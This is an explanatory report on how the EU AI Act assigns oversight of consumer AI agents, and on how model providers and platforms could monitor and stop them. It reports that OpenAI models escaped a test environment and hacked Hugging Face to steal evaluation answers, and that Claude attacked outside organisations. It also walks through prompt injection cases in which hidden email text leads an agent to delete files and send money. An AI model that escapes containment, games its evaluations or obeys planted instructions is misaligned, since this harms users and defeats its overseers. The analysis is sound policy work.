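# Model providers and platforms as residual overseers of consumer AI agents

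## Consumer agents and the missing deployer

A consumer agent is an AI system that takes actions for a private person outside any professional activity. It sends messages, buys things, books trips and deletes files, whereas a chatbot produces an answer and leaves the reader to act on it. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a joint body of four British regulators, makes a similar distinction in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), which describes an agent as a system that takes in data, makes decisions and carries out actions. It may break a goal into subtasks, use other software, make payments and store a memory of past dealings. A system is an agent if it works in a loop, planning a step, taking it and going on to the next with limited supervision; looking things up on the web is not enough by itself.

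Laws on the human oversight of AI usually rely on an organisation, such as a hospital or a bank, to assign people to watch the system it uses, but a private person has no staff to assign. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, for example, divides oversight between the company that supplies a system and the organisation that uses it, and exempts people who use AI in their private lives. The remaining possible overseers are the user and the companies behind the agent: the developer of the model, the seller of the agent, and the maker of the operating system, browser or app store through which the agent runs.

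### What the agents do

In March 2026 the DRCF still thought that most agents in use needed close supervision and could handle only a few steps, such as submitting an expense claim. Products launched since then can do much more. Meta presented its personal agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026. *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails* (Revell, 2026) reports that Muse can send emails, book travel, make payments, sell a car and get a bill lowered. It does so autonomously "if you trust it to do that" (Bell, 2026, *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop, send emails*). In October Anthropic opened Claude Duet as a research preview to paying subscribers on a waiting list, according to *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* (CBS News). OpenAI has Dots, and *Your AI agent will run your errands* (Mithun MK) names OpenClaw, Hermes and Google's Gemini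 Spark as other examples.

People mostly use consumer agents for routine tasks. In *How I’m Using AI Agents*, the journalist Caplan (2026) describes testing a dozen, including Dots. In one week his agents booked train tickets, briefed him on the night's important email and found a contract he had overlooked. They can also act without waiting for a request. The technology columnist Siegler (2026), in *Blame My AI Agent*, has let agents take over his inbox and expects "my AI agent didn't flag this for me" to become a common excuse. Both write about technology for a living and are hardly typical users, but their accounts show that people hand over the inbox so that they can stop looking at it.

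Each of these products involves a model, an agent and a host platform. The model, which is trained on large amounts of data and can do many different tasks, works out what to do next. The agent is the finished product built around the model, with an interface, a memory and connections to the user's mail, files and money. The host platform is the operating system, browser or app store through which the user installs the agent or the agent reaches other software.

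EU law has no separate category for AI agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and will itself count as an AI system, since it usually has some form of interface. The rules for both general-purpose models and AI systems therefore apply, though the Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

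One company may have several of these roles. Anthropic develops the Claude models and offers Duet under its own name. Google has a model, an agent, a browser and a mobile operating system. A smaller firm may sell an agent that runs on another company's model under contract, in which case the company that knows the product is not the one that knows the model.

### An email with instructions in it

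An agent that handles email reads a lot of text that its user did not write. The model receives the user's request and the mailbox contents as one body of text, and it has no fully reliable way to distinguish the user's instructions from those a stranger has planted in a message. Security researchers call planting such instructions prompt injection. In an example on OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT agent, a user asks the agent to check the calendar and recent emails and find a restaurant for a group dinner. While researching, the agent finds a malicious comment with instructions to fetch a password reset code from the user's Gmail and send it to a hostile website.

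OpenAI lists its defences on the same page: confirmations before high-impact actions, refusal of disallowed tasks, monitoring for prompt injection, and a "watch mode" in which the user must supervise the agent on certain sites. It adds that these measures do not eliminate all risks and that it is still important for users to monitor the agent.

In a hypothetical case, a private person asks an agent to tidy their inbox and pay any small bills it finds there, and gives it access to email, cloud storage and a payment account. One message looks like an ordinary newsletter, but somebody has hidden instructions in it, in white letters on a white background, to delete the family photo archive and send 900 euros to an account the user has never heard of. The agent does both while the user is at work, and the user finds out in the evening.

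The agent used access that the user had freely given it, so the two orders could look like the customer's own to the storage company and the payment company. The agent's speed makes the problem worse. The DRCF warns that users may find the steps difficult to follow when an agent compares offers, accepts terms and pays almost at once, and in this case the user was not trying to follow them.

### The provider's half and the deployer's half

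Most of the AI Act's duties fall on providers or deployers. *Article 3* in the European Commission's consolidated text defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether paid or free. This covers both model providers and agent providers. A deployer is a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except for private use. The Act defines no specific role for host platforms, although an app store might count as a distributor, which is anyone else in the supply chain who makes a system available on the EU market.

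For human oversight the division matters most with high-risk systems, a category that depends largely on what a system is intended for, and one whose rules begin to apply only in December 2027. *Article 14* in the European Commission's text contains the provider's half. The provider must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. It can build measures into the system before sale, or identify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. Either way, the people in charge of oversight must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

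- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on what a machine produces;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

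*Recital 73*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also calls for operating limits, where appropriate, that the system cannot override.

*Article 26*, in the European Commission's text, sets out the deployer's duties. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must monitor the system in line with the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk, they must suspend its use and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. They must report serious incidents immediately and keep the system's automatic logs, where they control them, for at least six months. Deployers can largely decide how to organise this.

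So the provider supplies the stop button, and the deployer supplies somebody who knows when to press it. Neither half is worth much alone.

### The private user drops out

Two provisions exclude the private user from this scheme. Under Article 3(4), a person who uses an AI system "in the course of a personal non-professional activity" is not a deployer. Under Article 2(10), the Act does not apply to the obligations of deployers who are natural persons engaged in a "purely personal non-professional activity". Strictly speaking, the second provision exempts people whom the first already excludes. The Commission reads the two together, and either way the owner of a personal agent does not have to appoint anyone, monitor anything, keep a log or report an incident.

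The exclusion does not cover professional activity, which the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) defines as activity that brings a person regular economic gain or otherwise belongs to a business, trade, occupation or freelance practice. The exclusion covers a householder who runs facial recognition at the front door, but not a freelance journalist who uses such a system for work, or a criminal, even one who gains nothing from the crime. Someone who uses one agent for both client mail and family mail would presumably be a deployer only for the client mail. Other laws, such as data protection and consumer law, still apply to everybody. Most importantly, the exclusion covers only the user. In the Commission's example, an autistic person privately uses an emotion recognition system. The system remains high-risk and its provider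 must comply with the Act in full, but the user has no obligations under it.

Nothing in these articles transfers the user's half to the provider. The provider of a high-risk system sold to private people must still meet Article 14, but that article is about equipping overseers, and the duty to appoint them is in Article 26, which binds deployers. The gap is visible in the wording. The provider must supply the system "to the deployer" in such a way that the people "to whom human oversight is assigned" can do their work, and instructions for use are defined as information for the deployer. Article 14 describes two kinds of oversight measure, and when the buyer is a private person, nobody is bound to carry out the kind that the provider leaves to the deployer. A sensible regulator would probably insist that such a provider build its measures into the product, which would improve the stop button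 but still leave nobody assigned to use it.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) suggest that the company running a consumer agent is not its deployer. In the guidelines, authority over a system means taking responsibility for the decision to deploy it and for how it is actually used. A deployer does not need technical control over the system's operation, so long as it decides how and for what purposes to use the system. On this test, authority lies with the person who hands over the inbox, and that person is exempt. This holds even when the agent works on the company's servers, as it often does, and the company can see at least as much of the process as the user can. The guidelines use a company that offers an AI agent to consumers under its own name as an example of a provider.

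However, the agents that Caplan describes act unprompted, and when an agent picks its own task, the company that designed it to do so has arguably helped decide how it is used. The Commission has not addressed that argument. Its guidelines are not binding in any case, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation.

In strict law, the gap matters less than it first appears, because Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones. An agent that sorts mail and pays bills may well fall outside the high-risk category, in which case even a firm using it would have no duties under Article 26. But the Act's working model of human oversight is the division of labour between provider and deployer in those two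 articles, and private use removes the deployer whatever the level of risk.

The exemption is easy to defend, because it would be unreasonable to fine private individuals for failing to keep logs. It also did little harm while they used AI mainly to produce text and pictures, because the output usually passed through a person before it had any effect. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents break the assumption that a human user necessarily stands between an AI system and its effects. EU lawmakers wrote the Act before agents were in wide use. They acknowledged in Recital 13 in the European Commission's text that the use of a system can affect people other than its deployer, but they did not assign anyone else to oversee private use.

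In practice, oversight falls back on the user. OpenAI advises users to keep monitoring the agent, so private people are expected to do voluntarily what the law requires of organisations with trained staff. Gardhouse and colleagues mention a similar pattern in the United States, where some software companies have pushed risk management onto end users. They observe that this can undermine risk management when the people responsible lack practical control. Siegler's inbox illustrates the difficulty, since watching his agent would save him little effort over answering the email himself.

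If the newsletter in the example of the photo archive and the 900 euros had instead reached a high-risk agent in a company's accounts department, the company would have had to put a trained person in charge of the agent, with the authority to halt it. It would have had at least six months of logs to show which message set the agent off. On discovering that the agent could do such things in ordinary use, the company would have had to suspend it and warn the provider, who might then have protected other customers. In the private case, no one has any of these duties as a deployer. This leaves open who could have noticed that an agent asked to tidy a mailbox had begun to delete photographs, who could have stopped it before the money left the account, and who must answer to the user for the loss.

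## What a residual overseer would do and which companies could do it

A residual overseer is the party left to watch, limit and stop an agent when no professional deployer does so. No current law uses the term, and it is vague without an account of what overseeing an agent involves.

### Five functions

Engineers faced a version of this question long before there were AI agents. Thomas Sheridan, who studied people supervising automated machinery, divided the supervisor's job into planning the task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring the work, intervening when necessary and learning for the next time. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, apply his scheme to agents and add a moral element: whoever sets an agent's terms must answer for what it does, even without being at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions. Shi and DiFranzo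 (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, follow a single action from the permission that allowed it to the point where an affected person can challenge it. Together the two accounts suggest five functions:

- setting limits in advance: deciding which accounts the agent may touch, how much it may spend and when it must ask first;
- observing: following the agent's work closely enough to notice when it departs from the task;
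- intervening: pausing the agent or blocking a single action before the damage happens;
- correcting afterwards: undoing or repairing what one still can, and changing the product so that the same thing does not happen to the next user;
- answering for the result: explaining to the person harmed what happened, accepting outside judgement and providing a remedy where one is due.

Different parties can perform different functions, and software will do much of the observing. Kolt notes in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that developers can design agents to record their own activity in detail, which nobody can do with a human agent.

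Baum and colleagues show why observing an agent is difficult, using the example of a mail agent that handles dozens of items an hour for the head of a research group. Like Siegler, she would save little time if she reviewed every action, but if she only checks the general pattern occasionally, she may miss the one message that reveals something confidential. They propose that she do most of her work before and after the agent runs. She first writes down rules, values and the conditions under which the agent must come back to her, and later inspects the logs and revises the rules. Few consumers will write such a document, so most of the limits on a consumer agent will probably be the company's default settings.

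Intervening and correcting are also hard. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that an automatic kill switch works only if someone has foreseen the event that should trigger it, and that a rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to. An overseer may be able to restore a deleted file, but usually cannot recover a payment that has reached a thief.

Public writing on agents covers observing them much more than what should follow. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public documents, 46 of them research papers and the rest mainly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance texts. They found monitoring traces clearly visible in 37, but the placement of checkpoints in only 6, a means of recovery in 2 and a way to contest the result in 1. Their count covers what the documents disclose, not what companies do internally, and a research paper has little reason to describe a complaints procedure.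 Still, their worry is a good one, because a log that the user reads after the money has gone leaves the user to do the checking when nobody can intervene.

### Power, duty and liability

A company may be able to oversee an agent, may be legally required to do so, and may have to pay for harm the agent does. Any one of these can be true without the others.

A company can have the power to stop an agent without a duty to oversee it or liability for the harm it causes. Suppose an agent works through an extension that one company sells for another company's browser. The browser's maker could disable the extension on every computer where it runs. But the AI Act defines no role for host platforms, so it gives the browser's maker no duty to oversee the agent. If the browser itself worked properly, an injured user would also struggle to find grounds for suing its maker.

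A small firm that sells a high-risk agent built on another company's model may have a duty to provide oversight that it lacks the means to design. Article 14 requires the firm to enable people to interpret the agent's output and detect its failures. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this takes detailed knowledge of the model, which the Act's disclosure rules do not oblige the model provider to share. An authority can fine the firm for failing to comply even if the agent has harmed nobody. If the agent does harm somebody, the Act gives that person no right to sue, so they must rely on other law.

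An insurer that has agreed to cover a customer against online fraud is liable for the customer's loss even though it never saw the agent, could not have stopped it and had no duty to try.

A company's ability to stop an agent does not show that the law requires it to do so, and whether the law should require it is a separate question. But a duty to stop agents achieves little if it falls on a company that cannot see them, so it makes sense to start with what each company can see and stop.

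### Four arrangements

How much power a company has depends mostly on where the model and the agent run. A company sees most when it develops the model, sells the agent and runs both on its own servers, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, describes ChatGPT agent as working inside a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, with its own browser and limited network access. The user's request, the model's output and every click pass through OpenAI's machines, and both OpenAI and the user can stop the work. But OpenAI cannot directly see whether the outcome is harmful, because a transfer of 900 euros to a thief looks much the same on its servers as one to a plumber.

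Outsiders can check very little of this oversight. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), a paper by the developers of an assistant called Fo, reports that they could not compare Fo with its closest commercial rivals because those run only inside their makers' own services and offer no way to connect a test. The companies that make such assistants are largely the only ones able to judge how well they oversee them.

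A model provider sees less when another company's agent calls the model through an API, an interface for developers. The agent provider's software sends text to the model provider and receives text back. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes what a model provider can learn from that traffic. Anthropic can follow a whole workflow in its own programming agent, Claude Code. It has no reliable way to link separate requests from its customers' agents into one session, so it analysed 998,481 tool calls (requests by the model for some action) one at a time. It used Claude to read them and estimated that only 0.8% of the requested actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But it could not tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered took place, or whether a person later reviewed an action.

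The model provider also has blunt means of stopping such an agent. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) explains that the model provider's logs tie each request to an account, which belongs to whoever built and runs the agent. For a consumer product, that is normally the agent provider. If the model provider closes the account to protect one customer, it cuts off all of the agent provider's customers. It can instead refuse a single request, if it recognises the danger in time. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) noted that such filtering does not require a company to store anything, but that some providers let business customers switch off both logging and safety filters.

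EU law makes the same division. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the provider of the model and the provider of the agent then have different obligations.

A company that makes an operating system or browser with a built-in agent can closely observe what happens on the device. Perplexity's browser Comet, for instance, has direct access to the environment in which its agent works, according to Staufer and colleagues. If the company also develops the model, it can see nearly everything that the owner of a cloud app sees, and often the user's files and other programs too. If it rents the model, the model provider sees only text. A platform company that only hosts someone else's agent is in a weaker position. It may detect that a program is deleting files or opening a payment page, and it can block the program's access to them, but it does not know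 what the user asked for.

Lastly, a private person can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are available to anybody, and run it on a home computer. No model provider then receives any text. Chan and colleagues considered whether companies that rent out computing power could oversee agents that bypass the usual providers, but a single home computer uses too little computing power to attract notice the way a large deployment does.

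The software for such an agent is easy to get. OpenClaw is a widely used open-source assistant that anyone can install and connect to their accounts. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) describes its access to memory, local files, plugins and outside services. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that OpenClaw agents can install software, execute any command and modify their own configuration, and that the agents in its study took irreversible actions without recognising that they had gone beyond their competence. But OpenClaw users don't have to run the model at home. If they connect the program to a hosted model, a model provider again receives the text, and it can stop the agent much more precisely by closing the user's own account.

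The table shows what each party could see or stop with the access it has, but not whether any of them looks. "Affected services" are the companies on whose systems the agent acts, such as a photo storage company or a payment company.

| Arrangement | Instructions | Model's output | Actions | Harm | Who can stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent in the model provider's own cloud app | User; provider | Provider; user in part | Provider; affected services, each its own part | User; affected services in part; provider mostly through complaints | User; provider |
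| Another company's agent calling the model through an API | User; agent provider; model provider request by request | Agent provider; model provider | Agent provider; affected services; model provider sees requests for actions only | User; affected services in part; both providers mostly through complaints | User; agent provider; model provider by refusing a request or closing the agent provider's account |
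| Agent built into an operating system or browser | User; platform company; any separate model provider request by request | Platform company; any separate model provider | Platform company; affected services | User; affected services in part; platform company if it shows on the device | Platform company; user if the product allows it; any separate model provider as in the row above |
| Open-weight model on a home computer | User | User | User; operating system in part; affected services | User; affected services in part | User; operating system by blocking the program; affected services only by refusing their own part |

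### Why each company sees only part

Few companies see both an agent's output and the harm it causes. A model provider sees the model's instruction to delete files but may never learn whether any were deleted. The storage company knows the files are gone but doesn't know that the customer never wanted to delete them.

Chocron and colleagues call this an observability gap, and their main example involves two companies with far more expertise than any private user. In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack and began to reconstruct it. OpenAI separately noticed a problem in one of its evaluations. The companies learned whose agent it was only when their investigations connected, because the attack traffic included no standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to intervene.

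They propose that an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, put a distinctive string, such as an invented reference code, where the agent will read it. The agent passes the string to its model, and the body then asks the model provider to search its logs for that string within a narrow span of time. A match identifies an account, and the provider can warn the account holder or cut them off. The method was nearly perfect in tests on real agents when nobody tried to evade it. For operators who rewrite incoming text, the researchers use features of the content that the agent needs for its task and so cannot discard. But the method works only if somebody can still reach the agent and the provider has kept its logs, and it does not work for models on the user's own hardware. With a commercial consumer agent, the match would presumably identify only the agent provider's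 account, and that company would have to find the user.

Websites could help more if they knew they were dealing with an agent. Staufer and colleagues found that only 7 of the 30 agents they studied publish stable technical details that let websites recognise them, while 6 use identifiers like those of an ordinary Chrome browser. ChatGPT agent is the only one that signs its requests cryptographically, which lets websites verify where they come from.

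Gardhouse and colleagues describe the general situation as a "many-hands problem", in which no participant has a complete view of the risks or full responsibility for them. They add that the makers of the tools an agent uses often fall outside the AI Act's main categories. Researchers have not settled how to divide the work either. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) still treats as open questions who should monitor changes in an agent's behaviour after release and who may suspend or revoke its approval.

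### What companies disclose about monitoring and stopping

The AI Agent Index is the broadest survey of what companies say about these functions. Its latest edition covers 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 products for businesses, as they stood on 31 December 2025. The researchers read public documentation and sometimes tried out the interfaces, but did not test how the agents behave. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only 4 of the 30 sent substantive comments.

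Twenty of the 30 agents have a documented way to pause or stop them. For four others, Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n, the researchers found none, even though these agents carry out tasks autonomously. Three of the four are business products, whose customers have staff who could oversee them. Two consumer browser agents, Comet and Browser Use's agent, give users no easy way to step in between assigning a task and its completion. Five of the 30 agents offer some kind of watch mode for critical actions.

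Disclosure about monitoring is patchier. Ten agents show the user a detailed trace of their actions, and six show a summary of their reasoning. Twelve provide no monitoring of usage, or only a notice when the user reaches a usage limit. These figures mostly cover what the customer can see, so they don't show whether a company monitors its agents itself. They also predate Muse, Claude Duet and the wave of interest in OpenClaw.

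Outside China, almost all the agents depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini models, which may be the most useful finding for residual oversight. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer warns that a fault in one model could spread to hundreds of agents, but also sees an opportunity for monitoring. Three companies are easier to supervise than hundreds, although they see other firms' agents only through the API, one request at a time.

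### The newsletter again

Suppose the inbox agent that deleted the family photographs and sent away 900 euros had run in a model provider's own cloud app. The company would have had the user's request, the newsletter and the order to delete in one place, and its software could have read the hidden white letters as ordinary text. Software that compared the request with the actions could have detected that deleting a photo archive is not part of tidying a mailbox. The payment would have been harder to catch, because the user had asked the agent to pay bills, and only the amount and the unfamiliar account looked odd. A preset limit, such as asking before any payment to a new recipient, would have caught it without anyone having to work out what the user wanted. Afterwards the company could have shown the user which email caused the problem and protected its other customers, but it could not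 have recovered the money.

If another company had built the agent, the model provider might still have spotted the hidden instructions, because its model had to process the newsletter. It might also have seen the same newsletter arrive from several firms' agents and recognised a campaign that none of those firms could see. But it would not have known whether the photographs were gone. The agent provider was better placed to know that and to halt this user's agent, if it had built the means to do so.

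A browser with a built-in agent could have asked for confirmation on the payment page. Staufer and colleagues found that Comet did not pause for such confirmation, and even a user sitting at the screen would have had trouble interrupting it.

With an open-weight model at home, only the storage company and the payment company could have intervened between the newsletter and the loss. Either might have become suspicious and temporarily suspended the user's account, as banks do when they suspect fraud, but neither could have stopped the agent from trying something else. That evening, the user would have had no company to ask what the agent had done. The only full record would have been whatever log the program kept on the home computer, and an agent able to execute any command could have altered it.

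## The model provider's monitoring duties under the EU AI Act

Chapter V of the AI Act sets the rules for providers of general-purpose models. These rules bind the provider no matter who uses the model or why, so they still apply when the exemption for private use means that an agent has no deployer under the Act. They also apply now, unlike the high-risk rules. If the Act requires any company to monitor consumer agents today, the requirement is probably in this chapter.

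### What every model provider owes

Article 53 places four duties on a company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. The company must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, ready for the AI Office, which enforces these rules within the European Commission. It must give firms that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with copyright law, and it must publish a summary of the content it used for training. The first two duties do not apply to free and open-source models unless they pose systemic risk.

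None of this requires the company to monitor what the model does after release. The duty to inform other firms helps a little, since a firm that sells an inbox agent needs to know how vulnerable the underlying model is to hidden instructions. Such a firm can complain under Article 89(2) if it thinks a model provider has infringed Articles 53 to 55, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

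### Which models pose systemic risk

The Act reserves its heavier duties for models with systemic risk, which it defines narrowly. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also be able to spread at scale along the chain of companies that build on the model, and it must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because of its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

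Under Article 51, a general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that it belongs in this class. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, though it may argue that its model is an exception.

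The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, an alert needs a simple majority of the panel. Annex XIII lists the criteria the Commission should consider. Some concern size, such as the number of parameters and the amount of training data, and others concern reach, such as the number of registered users. Point (e) covers capabilities, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, and the Commission says these can be decisive. So a fairly small model that is unusually good at acting by itself could be designated.

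The threshold probably covers the models that matter most here. Almost all the agents in the AI Agent Index that come from outside China depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini, and the best models in those families are about as advanced as any on the market. But the systemic-risk classification applies to the model, not to agents built on it. Harming an individual user, for example by deleting their photographs, does not make an agent a systemic risk, and a firm does not take on the model provider's duties by building a careless agent on a systemic-risk model.

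### What Article 55 adds

The provider of a model with systemic risk must also:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may come from the model's development, its release or its use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, without undue delay;
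- give the model and the hardware it runs on adequate cybersecurity protection.

The word "use" in the second item is the main reason to think that Article 55 requires a company to monitor its model after release. The article does not explain how to do this, but the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The Code is voluntary. A company that signs and follows it can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while any other company must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

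Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. When the Code came out, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, which now offers the personal agent Muse, publicly refused to sign at that time. A company that refuses is still bound by Article 55, but it is harder for outsiders to know what the company has committed to do.

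### Watching the model after release

The Code requires post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analysing information on how a product behaves after release in order to correct it. Signatories must gather information about the model's capabilities, tendencies and effects, and use it to judge whether the systemic risks are still acceptable. The Code suggests methods without prescribing any one of them. A company might collect feedback from users, pay outsiders to find flaws, search public forums for signs of misuse, or analyse the model's inputs and outputs in ways that protect privacy. (Data protection law limits how far it can go with the last of these.)

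Under the Code, a signatory that builds its own model into its own products must monitor the model as part of those products. OpenAI must therefore monitor what GPT does inside ChatGPT agent, and Anthropic must do the same for Claude inside Claude Duet. When another firm sells the agent, the model provider must still monitor the model, but it can see only what the API allows.

The Code's provisions on risk assessment also cover agents. They list autonomous action and long-term planning among the capabilities that can give rise to systemic risk, and access to tools, interaction with other AI systems and the level of human oversight among the circumstances that can do so. A signatory therefore has to consider that nobody may be watching an agent, as is normal for one that manages an inbox. But it does so to estimate a risk to society, and the Code does not direct it to provide the missing oversight.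 The Code's suggested safety measures include techniques for a safe "ecosystem" of agents, such as ways to identify the model behind an agent, which would help with a problem that websites have today.

### Reporting serious incidents

Article 55 says "without undue delay", and the Code turns this into deadlines. They run from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and they depend on the kind of harm. The first report is due within:

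- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of the model's weights (its trained parameters);
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment, or for a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

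These categories come largely from the Act's general definition of a serious incident, which depends on how bad the harm is and does not require it to be widespread. If a consumer agent contributed to a single death, its model provider would have to report it, even though one death is not a systemic risk in the Act's sense. Incident reporting is therefore the part of Chapter V that comes closest to protecting individuals. But a provider can only report incidents it finds out about. The Code requires signatories to look for incidents in outside sources such as news reports, and to tell users and other firms how to report one. Even so, members of the Scientific Panel have warned that many incidents may go unreported, according to a Euronews article that Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises.

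### Who in the company is responsible

Under Article 26, a professional deployer must assign oversight to competent people and support them. The closest equivalent for model providers is Commitment 8 of the Code. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a signatory must allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. In a typical company, a board committee might oversee the risks, the heads of research or product would own them and manage them day to day, a chief risk officer would support and monitor that work, and internal auditors would check that it all works.

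The company must describe the allocation in its safety framework. It must also give the people concerned enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. Somebody at a signatory therefore has the job of watching a model that may have hundreds of millions of users, whereas a deployer's overseer watches one system in one workplace.

### What the Commission can do

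Articles 91 to 93 give the Commission increasingly intrusive powers. Article 91 lets it demand the documentation that a provider must keep and any further information it needs to check compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if that information is insufficient or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Office can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and require access to the model, including its source code. Article 93 lets the Commission require the provider to comply with its obligations, to reduce a risk about which an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

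Fines back all of these powers. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum at 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A provider can be fined without having caused any harm. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request for information, answering it misleadingly or blocking an evaluation is punishable by itself.

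Providers have had to meet their obligations since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not use these powers until 2 August 2026. EUbusiness notes that models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. An implementing regulation on how to run evaluations and proceedings for fines followed on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The postponement of the high-risk rules did not delay any of this.

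The Commission calls technical "compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and keeps its formal powers for cases in which dialogue is not enough. When a journalist asked about the OpenAI incidents on 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Withdrawing a model would be a drastic remedy for a problem with a consumer agent, because it could stop every agent built on that model, including the great majority that had caused no problems.

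### The 2026 inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first real use of these powers followed the intrusions of summer 2026. In the Hugging Face case, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and exploited an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet. The Next Web reports that they were trying to cheat on their evaluation by stealing the hidden answers. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. Reuters reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already in talks with both companies on 31 July, two days before it acquired its powers.

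The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests went to some developers of the most advanced models, whom the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not name. The Commission asked how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor the use of a model once it is public. The last question bears on consumer agents. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

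A separate set of requests in October dealt with the intrusions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, dated 25 November, confirms that the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information on "recent loss-of-control incidents". The Scientific Panel helped write the questions. The AI Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices. The notice cites no article of the Act, but Article 91 covers requests of this kind, and the questions correspond closely to the duties in Article 55.

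As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had only sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies, a spokesperson told Bloomberg. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings, which might open in December or January. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

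The AI Act may not apply when a model escapes during testing, because it exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. MLex (2026) notes that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear how the Act treats a model that escapes from a supposedly contained test. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that it was a stretch to say that an escaped agent had been put into service. An unnamed Commission official replied, in effect, that the Commission will leave testing alone until a model gets out and affects the EU market, at which point the Act becomes enforceable.

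Scannell's reading fits the wording of the exemption better. The Commission can answer that Article 55 expressly covers systemic risks from a model's development, wording that would mean little if events during development never counted. The outcome may depend largely on whether the models that escaped, or closely related ones, were already on sale.

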